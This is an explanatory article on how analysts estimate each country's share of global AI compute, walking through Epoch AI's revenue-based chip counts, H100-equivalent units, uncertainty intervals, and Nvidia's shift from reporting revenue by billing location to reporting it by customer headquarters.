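# How analysts estimate each country's share of the world's AI compute

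## What a national share of AI compute measures

AI compute is the combined calculating capacity of chips built for artificial intelligence. These chips do an enormous number of simple multiplications and additions at the same time, and training or running an AI model consists almost entirely of these operations. The best-known AI chips are Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units). Google designs its own, called TPUs, Amazon has a line named Trainium, and Huawei in China makes the Ascend series. According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview from the research group Epoch AI, Nvidia's H100 cost $34,000 at its release in 2022, and the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025.

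Companies mount AI chips in servers, often eight to a machine, and house the servers in data centers, which have the power supply, cooling and cabling to run thousands of chips at once. Many users of AI compute own none of it. They rent chips from a cloud company and use them over a network, and the chips may be on another continent. The very large cloud companies, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, are called hyperscalers. As of early 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers of ChatGPT and Claude, owned hardly any of the compute they used, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's main suppliers were Microsoft, Oracle and a smaller specialist called CoreWeave, and Anthropic's were Amazon and Google.

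Compute limits how large a model a company can train and how many people it can serve, so governments want to know how much of it each country has. Analysts usually answer with a percentage. For example, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that 72% of the world's AI compute had gone to the United States since 2022. Epoch AI derives this figure from customs records. All such figures are estimates because nobody has counted the chips.

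Counting the chips would be hard. Chip companies do not consistently publish exact sales. Nvidia has disclosed the most, according to Epoch AI's guide to its sales database, while Google does not disclose TPU volumes at all, according to *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025). After a sale, regulators have no general way to look up where a chip is. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), assessed techniques that would help regulators locate chips, but these were still a proposal. Some owners also have good reason to hide their chips. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have still diverted hundreds of thousands of chips, according to Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?*

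### The fraction

A national share is one quantity divided by another:

share of a country = AI compute assigned to that country ÷ AI compute in the world

Above and below the line, compute is a sum over types of chip:

compute = (chips of type A × speed of type A) + (chips of type B × speed of type B) + …

Before estimating a country's share of AI compute, an analyst has to decide which processors count as AI chips, how to assign chips to countries, which date or period to use, and what unit to measure speed in.

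The choice of processors mostly affects the world total by which a country's compute is divided. Epoch AI's sales database covers dedicated AI chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. It excludes gaming GPUs, which some people use for AI, and its data begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the rest. Epoch AI thinks these five companies' chips make up the large majority of the world's capacity, but the remainder can still matter for a single country. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that a database covers 95% of the world's compute and gives a country a 10% share, and that the missing 5% is all in that country. Its true share is then 14.5%, and every other country's is slightly lower than the database implies. The fraction of existing compute that a dataset records is called its coverage, and uneven coverage distorts shares much more than low coverage does.

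A country's share of AI compute can be less uncertain than the chip sales estimates behind it. Most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals for chip sales (the ranges that the estimators think have a 90% chance of containing the true value) span roughly a factor of two from bottom to top. If an analyst calculates a country's compute as a percentage of the world total, any error in that total appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the share and cancels. The error doesn't cancel if the two numbers come from different sources.

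### Located, owned and used

Suppose a manufacturer sells a server with eight H100s through its Singapore office, so the invoice has a Singapore address. The server is installed in a data center in Malaysia. An American cloud company owns it and rents it for a year to an AI developer in Japan.

The eight chips are Malaysian by location. Malaysia supplies their electricity, and its officials could inspect or close the building. The chips are American by ownership, since an American firm decides who may rent them and collects the rent. They are Japanese by use, because a Japanese firm runs its models on them. An analyst who worked from billing addresses would assign all eight to Singapore, though Singapore doesn't host, own or use them.

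Each rule is reasonable, and the choice between them depends on the question. Located compute is the relevant figure for strain on power grids. Used compute is more relevant to which countries' developers can train large models, but it is the hardest figure to get. None of the rules measures what a government controls. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) make a similar distinction for the whole AI supply chain, between the activities of firms headquartered in a country and activities on its soil. They link Swiss-headquartered companies to nine positions in the chain and Swiss territory to only one. For Vietnam, they link companies to one position and territory to four. They write that neither connection is enough on its own to establish government control.

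The eight chips enter the world total once if every country's figure follows the same rule. But an analyst who takes Malaysia's figure from a list of data centers and America's from a list of company fleets counts them twice, and the shares can then add up to more than 100%.

Some chips are also hard to assign under these rules. Epoch AI's database of chip owners assigns ownership informally and may credit a technology company with chips that it holds jointly with a data center developer or outside investors. Its category "China" means companies based in mainland China and does not imply state involvement. The database counts chips that Chinese customers rent abroad as the foreign cloud company's. Use is even harder to assign. A hyperscaler divides its chips among outside customers, its own AI laboratories and products such as search, and Epoch AI says it does not know which of these uses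 the most. If the Japanese developer in the example serves customers in Brazil, one could also argue about who is using the server.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used around 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, but the company owned almost none of it. Counting this compute by user instead of owner barely changes the national totals, because OpenAI's main suppliers are also American. If a foreign company had rented that much compute from the same suppliers, the choice of definition would have shifted a tenth or more of the world's compute from one country to another.

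### Stock and flow

The stock is all the chips that exist at a date, and the flow is the chips added during a period. Headlines about the growth of compute can refer to either. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that the stock grew about 3.3-fold a year from 2022. For the flow, Bogaart and colleagues report that the compute added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. These estimates don't conflict. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock's growth rate will gradually fall towards 2.5-fold as well.

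A country's share of the stock of compute can differ widely from its share of the flow. Suppose the world has 10 million units of compute and a country has 2 million, or 20%. Over the next year the world adds 20 million units and the country adds 1 million, so its share of the flow is 5%. The country's stock has grown by half, to 3 million units, but its share of the world's stock has fallen to 10% because the world total has tripled to 30 million.

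The 72% figure adds up the flow of new chips since 2022, so it is a fair estimate of the stock if few of those chips have gone out of service. Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips from its sales totals, and chip lifetimes are disputed, but the omission has a limited effect. If additions grow 2.5-fold every year, the latest year accounts for 60% of everything ever shipped, the latest two years for 84%, and chips more than three years old for about 6%. Scrapping all of those old chips would barely change the world total, though it would greatly reduce the total of a country that bought early and then stopped.

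There is also a gap between a chip's sale and its first use. Nvidia and other vendors record revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler that has yet to ship the chips. Installation then takes more weeks or months. Epoch AI's ownership figures do exclude unsold inventory. Because the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, a three-month delay between delivery and switching on would make the running stock about a fifth smaller than the delivered stock. A uniform delay does not change national shares, but a country whose new data centers wait longer for a grid connection has a smaller share of running chips than of delivered ones.

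### The H100-equivalent

Analysts need a common unit to add up different kinds of chips. The basic measure of a chip's speed is FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, where one operation is a single multiplication or addition. This speed depends on whether the chip stores each number in 32, 16 or 8 bits. Halving the bits reduces precision but roughly doubles the speed. Epoch AI uses 8-bit speeds, reasoning that major AI laboratories now train in 8-bit formats and that running models in 8 bits is also common. Federal Reserve (2026) data on large groups of AI chips use 16-bit speeds.

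Trillions of operations per second are hard to picture, so analysts often divide by the speed of a familiar chip. One H100-equivalent is the rated compute of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI's documentation lists Google's old TPU v3 at 123 trillion 8-bit operations per second and 0.062 H100-equivalents, which puts the H100 at about 1,979 trillion. Halving that for 16-bit operations gives about 990 trillion. Huawei's Ascend 910B is usually rated at 320 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and its 8-bit rating is twice that. One 910B is therefore 0.32 H100-equivalents in either format (320 ÷ 990 in 16-bit, 640 ÷ 1,979 in 8-bit).

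| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillion per second) | 8-bit speed (trillion per second) | H100-equivalents, 16-bit | H100-equivalents, 8-bit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia H100 | about 990 | 1,979 | 1 | 1 |
| Nvidia A100 | about 312 | about 624 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 320 | 640 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 800 | about 1,600 (assumed) | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The number format makes no difference in any of these rows because each chip, like the H100, doubles its speed when the number of bits halves. It does matter for a chip with no 8-bit mode, because Epoch AI uses the chip's 16-bit speed in the 8-bit comparison, which gives the chip half the weight it would have in a 16-bit comparison. The 910C could be a similar case. Huawei's 8-bit rating for it is not public, so Josh You and colleagues assume that it is about double the 16-bit rating. If the chip gained no speed from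 8-bit numbers, it would count as 0.40 H100-equivalents instead of 0.81, and an 8-bit estimate of China's compute would be lower.

Leaving out the number format is a worse mistake. The Federal Reserve's chart of planned construction treats clusters below 10^20 operations per second differently from larger ones. The Federal Reserve means 16-bit operations, so the threshold is about 101,000 H100s. A reader who assumed 8-bit operations would think it was about 50,000.

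### Counts, rated speed and measured performance

Counting chips is the simplest way to measure a country's share of AI compute, but it is a poor one because chips differ in speed. Nvidia accounted for about half of the AI chips sold by late 2025 but over 66% of the computing capacity, because its chips are faster than average. Similarly, if one country has 100,000 A100s and another has 31,500 H100s, the two have the same total rated speed, but the first has 76% of the chips. Counts also differ in what they treat as one chip. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced shipments of 6 million Blackwell GPUs through October 2025, but he counted each of the two pieces of silicon in a Blackwell package separately. The ordinary count is 3 million.

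Rated speed accounts for all this, but it is a theoretical figure, and Epoch AI calls it an imperfect proxy for real work. To generate text, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly, and its arithmetic units sit idle if the memory is slow. A chip with a high FLOP/s rating but mediocre memory can therefore perform worse than its rating suggests. Large models also run across many chips, so performance depends on how quickly the chips pass results to one another.

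*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an index of how well chips run finished models, which is called inference. The index includes memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. Using that index, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, also by Li, found that the world's capacity for agentic inference, in which models carry out long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while rated 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Per unit of rated speed, chips had therefore become about 1.8 times as useful for this kind of work.

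That is enough to change a national share substantially. Suppose two countries have the same rated compute, but one's chips match the average at the start of Li's year and the other's match the average at the end. Each would have half of their combined total in 8-bit H100-equivalents, but their shares of capacity for agentic inference would be about 36% and 64%. The gap for training could be larger or smaller, since the index concerns inference.

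Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI systems, tests hardware directly. It replays the recorded work of real coding agents on the hardware and finds how many agents it can serve at once, per megawatt of measured power, at a speed users would accept. This is much closer to what buyers care about than a FLOP/s rating, but the tester needs a working system with tuned software for every chip in the comparison. Rated speed can be read from a datasheet, which is where Epoch AI gets most of the specifications in its hardware database.

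## Counting the world's AI chips from revenue and production

A country's share of AI compute needs a world total to divide by. The most detailed public estimate of that total is Epoch AI's sales database, and most of it starts from money. Chip companies publish their revenue every quarter even when they keep their unit sales to themselves. An analyst who knows the revenue from a chip and its average selling price can therefore work out the number sold:

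chips sold = revenue from the chip ÷ average selling price

compute = chips sold × speed of the chip

If a company sells several chip models, the analyst first has to divide its revenue among them. Companies usually disclose the total, but the division and the prices are mostly estimates.

### Nvidia, step by step

Epoch AI starts with the revenue that Nvidia reports for its Data Center division. Nvidia splits this into Compute, which is mostly GPUs and servers, and Networking, which is the cables and switches that connect them. Epoch AI uses only the Compute revenue, which was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025 and $111.0 billion in the following nine months. It assumes that 95% to 99% of this came from hardware and the rest from software and cloud services.

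Nvidia doesn't consistently publish revenue by model, but analysts can estimate the split from its remarks to investors. The Hopper generation, mainly the H100 and H200, dominated sales in 2023 and 2024. In the quarter to January 2025, Nvidia reported $11 billion from Blackwell, the next generation, which was about a third of data center revenue. A quarter later, Blackwell brought in nearly 70% of Compute revenue. The H20 is a heavily weakened Hopper chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, so Epoch AI estimates its revenue partly from China's share of Nvidia's sales, which was about 13% in 2024.

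Prices are harder to estimate because Nvidia doesn't publish them for these chips. In March 2024, CNBC reported that analysts generally put the H100 at $25,000 to $40,000. Six months later, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis put it at $20,000 to $23,000. Some of the disagreement is about what the price includes. By one estimate, a complete server with eight H100s sells for about 38% more than the eight GPUs alone. Nvidia sells some servers itself, so its revenue per GPU is a little higher than the price of a bare GPU. Epoch AI allows for this by using wide price ranges of $25,000 to $32,000 for a Hopper chip in 2024 and $22,000 to $30,000 in 2025.

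The table below shows the calculation for July to September 2025, using units, prices and speeds from Epoch AI's January 2026 data. The revenue column is units multiplied by price, which gives the revenue the method assigned to each chip model.

| Chip | Revenue | Price per chip | Chips sold | H100-equivalents per chip | Total H100-equivalents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B300 (Blackwell) | $23.3 billion | $43,000 | 541,000 | 2.53 | 1,367,000 |
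| B200 (Blackwell) | $12.8 billion | $37,000 | 347,000 | 2.53 | 877,000 |
| H100 and H200 (Hopper) | $3.2 billion | $25,000 | 127,000 | 1 | 127,000 |
| H20 (Hopper, for China) | $0.2 billion | $12,000 | 17,000 | 0.15 | 3,000 |
| All four | $39.5 billion | | 1,032,000 | | 2,373,000 |

For the B300, $23.3 billion ÷ $43,000 gives about 541,000 chips. Each has 2.53 times the rated 8-bit speed of an H100, so together they make 1.37 million H100-equivalents. The total of $39.5 billion is plausible, since Nvidia's Compute revenue averaged $37 billion a quarter from February to October 2025 and was rising. Nvidia's fiscal quarters end about four weeks into each calendar quarter, so Epoch AI calculates calendar figures by assuming a constant rate of sales within each fiscal quarter. This makes the timing slightly less accurate when sales are growing fast.

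The division of revenue among chip models matters because some models provide much more compute per dollar than others. At the prices in the table, $1 billion buys about 68,000 H100-equivalents of B200s, 40,000 of H100s or 12,500 of H20s. If Epoch AI wrongly assigned $1 billion of B200 revenue to the H100, its estimate would be 28,000 H100-equivalents too low. For the same reason, a country's share of Nvidia's revenue can differ greatly from its share of the compute.

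Nvidia has provided one direct check. In late 2025, Jensen Huang said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs, for $100 billion, and 3 million Blackwells through October, excluding China in both cases. Epoch AI's model estimates 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. The Hopper match is weaker evidence than it looks. According to its change log, Epoch AI fixed a bug that had made its code use higher prices than intended. The model then produced more Hoppers than Nvidia had apparently disclosed, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions and ended up with almost the same count as before.

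The Blackwell comparison is a better test, and the model's estimate is 15% below Nvidia's number. Epoch AI suggests that it may have assumed slightly too high a price for Blackwells or assigned too much revenue to Hopper. If Nvidia's number is right, the model undercounts Blackwells by 460,000, equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s.

### AMD

The calculation for AMD's AI chips, the Instinct series, is the same as for Nvidia's, but AMD reports a single data center revenue figure that also includes its ordinary server processors. Epoch AI therefore has to estimate how much of that revenue comes from AI chips. AMD said that Instinct revenue exceeded $5 billion in 2024, and that revenue from its main Instinct line exceeded $1 billion in the second quarter of that year. Epoch AI estimates the other quarters from product launches and remarks to investors.

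AMD's data center revenue was $4.34 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Epoch AI estimated that roughly $1.7 to $2.4 billion of this came from Instinct chips and divided that amount among four models. In its January data, that comes to 114,000 chips, equivalent to about 203,000 H100s, or less than a tenth of Nvidia's compute for the quarter. AMD's prices are also uncertain. Microsoft reportedly paid about $10,000 per MI300X, and Epoch AI uses a range of $10,000 to $15,000 for that chip.

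### Google

Google uses most of its TPUs itself, so analysts can't count them from sales to outside customers. But Google buys the chips from Broadcom, which turns Google's designs into finished products, arranges manufacturing, and reports its AI semiconductor revenue. Epoch AI estimates Google's spending by subtracting the revenue that doesn't come from TPUs. For 2024, it started with $12.2 billion and kept the 65% to 70% that Broadcom attributes to custom chips, or $8 to $8.5 billion. It then subtracted the roughly $1 billion that Meta, the other main customer, reported spending with Broadcom, which left roughly $7 to $7.5 billion for Google. For 2025, Epoch AI estimates about $12 billion, based mostly on analysts' estimates of Google's share.

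To get the price of a TPU, Epoch AI adds up the cost of its parts and then adds Broadcom's profit:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

The gross margin is the fraction of the price that remains after production costs. Epoch AI estimates that a TPU v7 costs $4,600 to $5,500 to make. A chip that costs $5,000 to make sells for $12,500 at a 60% margin and $10,000 at a 50% margin, so the same spending buys a quarter more chips at the lower margin. Broadcom doesn't publish its margin on TPUs, so Epoch AI infers a range of 50% to 65% from comments by Broadcom executives. This gives a median price estimate of $12,000 for a v7. Outside estimates range from $8,000 to $13,000.

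The split among TPU models is the least documented step, and Epoch AI relies heavily on conversations with experts to estimate it. An error in the split can make the compute estimate badly wrong even when the chip count is nearly right. In January 2026, Epoch AI revised the split, assuming that Google's suppliers switch quickly from one model to the next, and also lowered its estimate of Broadcom's margin. It reports that the estimated number of TPUs rose by only about 5% but their combined compute rose by 36%, because the v6e delivers about three times as much rated compute per dollar as the older v5e.

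Newer figures show the same effect over time. Epoch AI's overview page *AI chips* puts Broadcom's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 at roughly 800,000 chips, or 2 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's January data put shipments in the third quarter of 2025 at a similar 781,000 chips, but only 0.8 million H100-equivalents.

Subtracting other customers' spending from Broadcom's revenue is also getting harder. According to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*, Broadcom has started shipping a chip for OpenAI as well as a new TPU, the v8i.

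### Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon

Amazon doesn't publish its Trainium revenue in a usable form, but in February 2026 it said that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed". Epoch AI takes this as the best estimate of the total at the end of 2025 and uses analysts' charts to help spread it over the preceding quarters.

Before this disclosure, Epoch AI had to infer the total number of Trainium2 chips from two data centers Amazon built for Anthropic. Updated estimates put about 1 million of the chips at the two sites at the end of 2025. Dividing that number by guesses for the sites' share of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips and for Anthropic's share of all Trainium2 chips gives a total of 1.9 million, with a range of 1.3 to 2.7 million. The result is quite sensitive to those guesses.

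Estimates for Amazon's other chips are less certain. Epoch AI estimates that 200,000 to 1 million older Trainium1 and Inferentia chips were delivered in 2024. These chips are only about 30% as fast as a Trainium2, so the wide range has less effect on estimates of total compute. As of February 2026, Epoch AI had not included the newer Trainium3.

Epoch AI has no revenue model for Huawei and chooses among outside estimates. For 2025, SemiAnalysis projected 152,000 of the older Ascend 910B and 653,000 of the newer 910C. The investment research firm Bernstein expected 350,000 of each, and the US Commerce Department estimated only 200,000 Ascends in total. Epoch AI gives most weight to SemiAnalysis, because its work is more detailed, and settles on 200,000 910Bs and 600,000 910Cs. That is about 530,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about 390,000 using Bernstein's numbers and the same per-chip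 speeds. The difference is about 1% of the AI compute the world added that year, but it greatly affects the estimate of China's total.

Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, publishes more about its sales than Huawei does. Its annual report lists 117,436 chips sold in 2025, including both cheap chips for small devices and the Siyuan 590, its data center chip. Epoch AI divides the revenue from the cheap chips by an estimated price of 471 yuan and gets about 7,200 chips. Subtracting these leaves about 110,000 Siyuan 590s. At 0.26 H100-equivalents each, they total roughly 29,000 H100-equivalents.

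| Designer | What companies disclose | What Epoch AI or other analysts estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia | Quarterly Compute revenue, and total Hopper and Blackwell shipments through October 2025 | Revenue by model, prices |
| AMD | Quarterly data center revenue, and two figures for AI chip revenue in 2024 | AI chip revenue in other quarters, revenue by model, prices |
| Google | Broadcom's AI revenue and roughly how much comes from custom chips | Google's part of it, production costs, Broadcom's margin, split by model |
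| Amazon | Total Trainium2 chips as of early 2026 | Timing of deliveries, numbers of all other models |
| Huawei | No sales figures that Epoch AI uses | Numbers of each model, some chip speeds |
| Cambricon | Chips made and sold, revenue by type of product | Number of data center chips, their speed |

### How the uncertainty intervals work

For Nvidia, AMD and Google, Epoch AI assigns a range to each uncertain input and runs a Monte Carlo simulation. The simulation draws a random value for every input from its range, calculates the number of chips, and repeats this many times. The middle result is the estimate, and the 5th and 95th percentiles are the ends of the 90% interval. Epoch AI draws prices from a log-normal distribution, in which a price is as likely to be more than 1.2 times the middle value as it is to be less than the middle value divided by 1.2.

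Most of the uncertainty in Epoch AI's B300 count, for example, comes from price. Epoch AI puts the price at about $38,000 to $49,000, so revenue of $23.3 billion would buy 612,000 chips at the low price and 475,000 at the high price. The published interval is 461,000 to 638,000. AMD's intervals are much wider. The interval for the MI325X in the same quarter is 8,000 to 36,000 chips. Epoch AI describes its intervals for Huawei chip numbers as "relatively unprincipled" in a note in its data, since there is no revenue model behind them.

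An interval can only include the errors that its makers thought of. Two company disclosures have tested these intervals, and the intervals did poorly both times. In their documentation, You and colleagues estimated a total of 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, with a plausible range of 2 to 3 million. Amazon later disclosed a figure of 1.4 million, far below that range. The correction removed about 740,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 5%, from the world total. If a country had been credited with 75% of the world's compute, including all of the nonexistent chips, the correction would lower its share by a little over one percentage point.

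The upper ends of Epoch AI's quarterly intervals for Blackwell through October 2025 add up to 2.97 million chips, just below the 3 million that Nvidia disclosed. A proper 90% interval for the total would be no wider than the sum of the quarterly intervals, and Nvidia had already disclosed its figure when Epoch AI generated them. The published intervals are therefore probably too narrow, at least for the newest chips.

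### Checking the count against the parts

There can't be more AI chips than there are parts to make them. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), only a few companies supply the three scarce inputs:

- Leading-edge logic wafers are the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut the parts of a chip that do the arithmetic. TSMC of Taiwan makes most of them.
- High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacks of fast memory that sit beside the logic. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it.
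- Advanced packaging joins the logic and the memory on one base. The main process is TSMC's CoWoS.

Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* lists checking the sales estimates as one purpose of the dataset. The method multiplies the estimated number of chips by the parts each one needs, allows for defective parts, and compares the result with the world's supply. For memory:

memory needed in dollars = chips × gigabytes per chip × price per gigabyte ÷ packaging yield

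The packaging yield is the fraction of chips that survive packaging. When a package fails, the memory inside is wasted. A B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM. At an assumed $15 per gigabyte, the 541,000 sold in the third quarter of 2025 contained about $2.3 billion of memory, before any losses. Epoch AI assumes that manufacturers use the memory about eight weeks before the chip is sold, so it assigns two-thirds of this, about $1.6 billion, to the previous quarter. That would be about a fifth of the world HBM market in that quarter, which Epoch AI estimates at $7.9 billion.

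Epoch AI estimates the supply of each part differently. For logic wafers, it divides TSMC's revenue from each generation of manufacturing by an estimated price per wafer. For example, TSMC earned $8.01 billion from its 3-nanometer wafers in the last quarter of 2025, or about 400,000 wafers at $20,000 each. SemiAnalysis estimated 385,000. For packaging, Epoch AI interpolates between published estimates of TSMC's capacity, which were 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 a year later. For memory, it mostly divides a supplier's HBM revenue by its market share.

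Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together used about 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025, 87% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity and only 10% of its leading-edge logic capacity. An earlier Epoch AI estimate put these shares at over 90% for both HBM and packaging and about 12% for logic, so the percentages move by several points between versions.

Packaging and memory were nearly used up, so they cap the number of chips that could have been made. If the four companies had used all of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity in 2025, they could have made only about 15% more chips of the same kinds. They could have made almost no more in the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, when they used 98% and 99% of that capacity. The supply of logic wafers gives no useful limit, because the four could have bought wafers that went to makers of phones and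 PCs.

Comparing estimated packaging demand with TSMC's capacity is a good check against large overcounts, but it is weaker against undercounts. If Epoch AI's chip count were 20% too low, estimated packaging demand would be too low as well, and analysts could mistake the difference for spare capacity or purchases by other customers. The limit is also uncertain because the supply estimates could be off by about 10%. Epoch AI considers the annual figures more reliable than the quarterly ones, which depend more on assumptions about timing. The comparison doesn't cover Chinese designers. Cambricon's chips, for example, come from the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, so TSMC's capacity doesn't limit them.

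One independent check supports Epoch AI's method of estimating a chip's production cost from its parts. When the United States blocked sales of the H20 to China in April 2025, Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of inventory. Epoch AI divided this by its estimate of the H20's production cost and got 600,000 to 700,000 chips, which matched independent reports. Epoch AI also uses this method for TPUs, but the check doesn't test its guess at Broadcom's margin.

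### The world total and its growth

When Epoch AI launched the database in January 2026, it put the world's cumulative AI compute at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The chips alone would draw over 10 gigawatts, around twice the average power consumption of New York City, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. At launch, the data for Nvidia and Google ended in autumn 2025. Epoch AI later put the total at about 20 million, including over 10 million sold in 2025. If the total grew 2.6-fold in 2026, the annual rate Li found for rated compute, it would reach roughly 50 million by the end of the year.

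Epoch AI used quarterly sales to calculate two growth rates, 3.3-fold a year since 2022 and about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It calculated the first by fitting an exponential trend to the compute sold in each quarter, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1, although the headline describes this rate as the growth of total capacity. The second rate is lower because its period excludes the surge of 2023.

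In the January data, sales rose 5.9-fold from 91,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2022 to 534,000 a year later. Between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025, they rose 2.9-fold, from 1.36 million to 3.89 million. A single trend line through all of these years averages the early surge with the slower growth that followed.

A small part of the 3.3-fold growth rate arises because the database covers AMD, Amazon and Huawei only from 2024, so recorded sales jump when they appear. Without those three, growth from the second quarter of 2022 to the third quarter of 2025 was about 3.2-fold a year instead of 3.4-fold.

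The stock has grown at about the same rate. Quarterly sales since 2022 add up to 5.0 million H100-equivalents by the end of September 2024 and 16.5 million a year later, a 3.3-fold increase. The correction to Amazon's numbers barely changes this ratio. The stock grew faster than sales because the world had so little compute to begin with. The world bought more than twice as much in that one year as in the preceding two and three-quarter years. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled over 2025 as a whole.

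Epoch AI sees some signs that sales growth has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia has begun shipping its next generation, Rubin, but had not recorded any Rubin revenue by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026.

### Chips outside the total

Epoch AI thinks the designers it leaves out account for less than 10% of the world's AI compute. It bases this on limited research into individual companies, supply chain data and a general sense that it would have heard of any other designer as large as AMD. Meta, one of the omitted designers, said in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its own chips, but most of these were probably old models with a small fraction of an H100's speed. The omitted designers also include Microsoft, Intel, Cerebras and Groq. All of these companies are American,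 so leaving them out probably lowers the American share a little. If the omitted chips made up 8% of the true world total and were all in the United States, an American share of 72% of the recorded chips would be 74% of all chips.

The total also includes retired chips, but this has little effect because most of the recorded compute comes from recent chips. Epoch AI thinks a typical chip lasts three to six years. Chips sold in 2022 make up less than 2% of the 16.5 million H100-equivalents recorded through September 2025, and chips sold in 2022 and 2023 together make up nearly 10%.

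The delay between delivery and installation is harder to allow for because the evidence differs between chip designers. Epoch AI counts most chips when the seller records the revenue. Amazon, however, announced that its chips had "landed", which could mean that they had arrived or that they were already running. Epoch AI thinks this ambiguity and the timing of the announcement could add about 10% uncertainty.

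Finally, sales totals leave out chips that have been made but not yet sold. According to Epoch AI, Reuters reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, probably for customers in China once the company had permission to export them. Their combined rated speed equaled that of about 700,000 H100s, more than that of all the Ascend chips Epoch AI thinks Huawei made that year.

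## Assigning chips to countries by their buyers

To split a world total into national shares, analysts must work out who bought the chips. They can use the table of revenue by country that Nvidia publishes every quarter, or they can divide the chips among the companies that own them and then assign each company to a country. Nvidia's table is quicker to use, but it doesn't show how many chips went to each country.

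### What "location" means in Nvidia's filings

In its report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission for the quarter ending in July 2025, Nvidia (2025) assigned revenue to countries by "the billing location of the customer", the address on the invoice. It warned that the end customer and the shipping location could be somewhere else.

Since its next filing, for the quarter that ended on October 26, 2025, Nvidia has assigned revenue by "the location of the customers' headquarters". It explained that the old basis often reflected "a customer's centralized invoicing location", although its products "were almost always shipped elsewhere". It also recalculated earlier periods, so figures for the July 2025 quarter are available on both bases. The right-hand columns below come from the comparison figures that Nvidia (2026) published a year later.

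| July 2025 quarter | By billing location | Share | By customer headquarters | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | $23.5 billion | 50% | $32.9 billion | 70% |
| Singapore | $10.2 billion | 22% | not listed separately | |
| Taiwan | $8.5 billion | 18% | $8.9 billion | 19% |
| China, including Hong Kong | $2.8 billion | 6% | $4.0 billion | 9% |
| Other | $1.8 billion | 4% | $1.0 billion | 2% |
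| Total | $46.7 billion | | $46.7 billion | |

The American share differs by 20 percentage points between the two halves of the table, even though the sales are identical. Joining an old table to a new one therefore creates a false jump in American purchases.

The new basis doesn't show who owns the chips either. In its 2026 filings, Nvidia specifies that it assigns revenue by the headquarters of its "direct customers", the companies that buy from Nvidia itself. Some of these are cloud companies, but others are distributors or manufacturers that build servers for other companies. If an American cloud company orders servers from a Taiwanese manufacturer that buys the GPUs from Nvidia, Nvidia counts the revenue as Taiwanese.

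### Singapore

Taken at face value, Nvidia's July 2025 billing table would mean that Singapore bought 22% of the company's products, nearly four times as much as China. Because Nvidia supplies about two-thirds of the world's AI compute, Singapore might then seem to account for about 14% of all new capacity.

In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia billed $23.7 billion to Singapore, or 18% of its revenue, but the company put shipments to the country at less than 2%, according to Voronoi (2025), a site that publishes data graphics. TrendForce's *Singapore States Less Than 1% of NVIDIA's Revenue Tied to Physical Shipments* (2025) reported that a Singaporean minister, Tan See Leng, put the share below 1% in February 2025. The billing figures therefore overstated deliveries to Singapore at least ninefold.

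In the July 2025 filing, Nvidia wrote that US-based customers had placed over 99% of the orders for export-controlled data center chips that it billed to Singapore. As a check, moving the whole Singapore row of the recalculated table to the United States gives an American share of 72%, close to the 70% that Nvidia found using customers' headquarters.

Part of the difference comes from Chinese companies, which also paid from offices abroad, so the old billing basis understated their purchases. The gap was widest in the quarter that ended in April 2025, when Nvidia billed $5.5 billion to China, or 13% of revenue. Counted by headquarters, China's total was $9.7 billion, or 22%. For the fiscal year to January 2025, counting by headquarters raises China's share from 13% to 19%. Epoch AI's estimate of H20 sales for 2024 used a share of about 13%, which matches the old basis.

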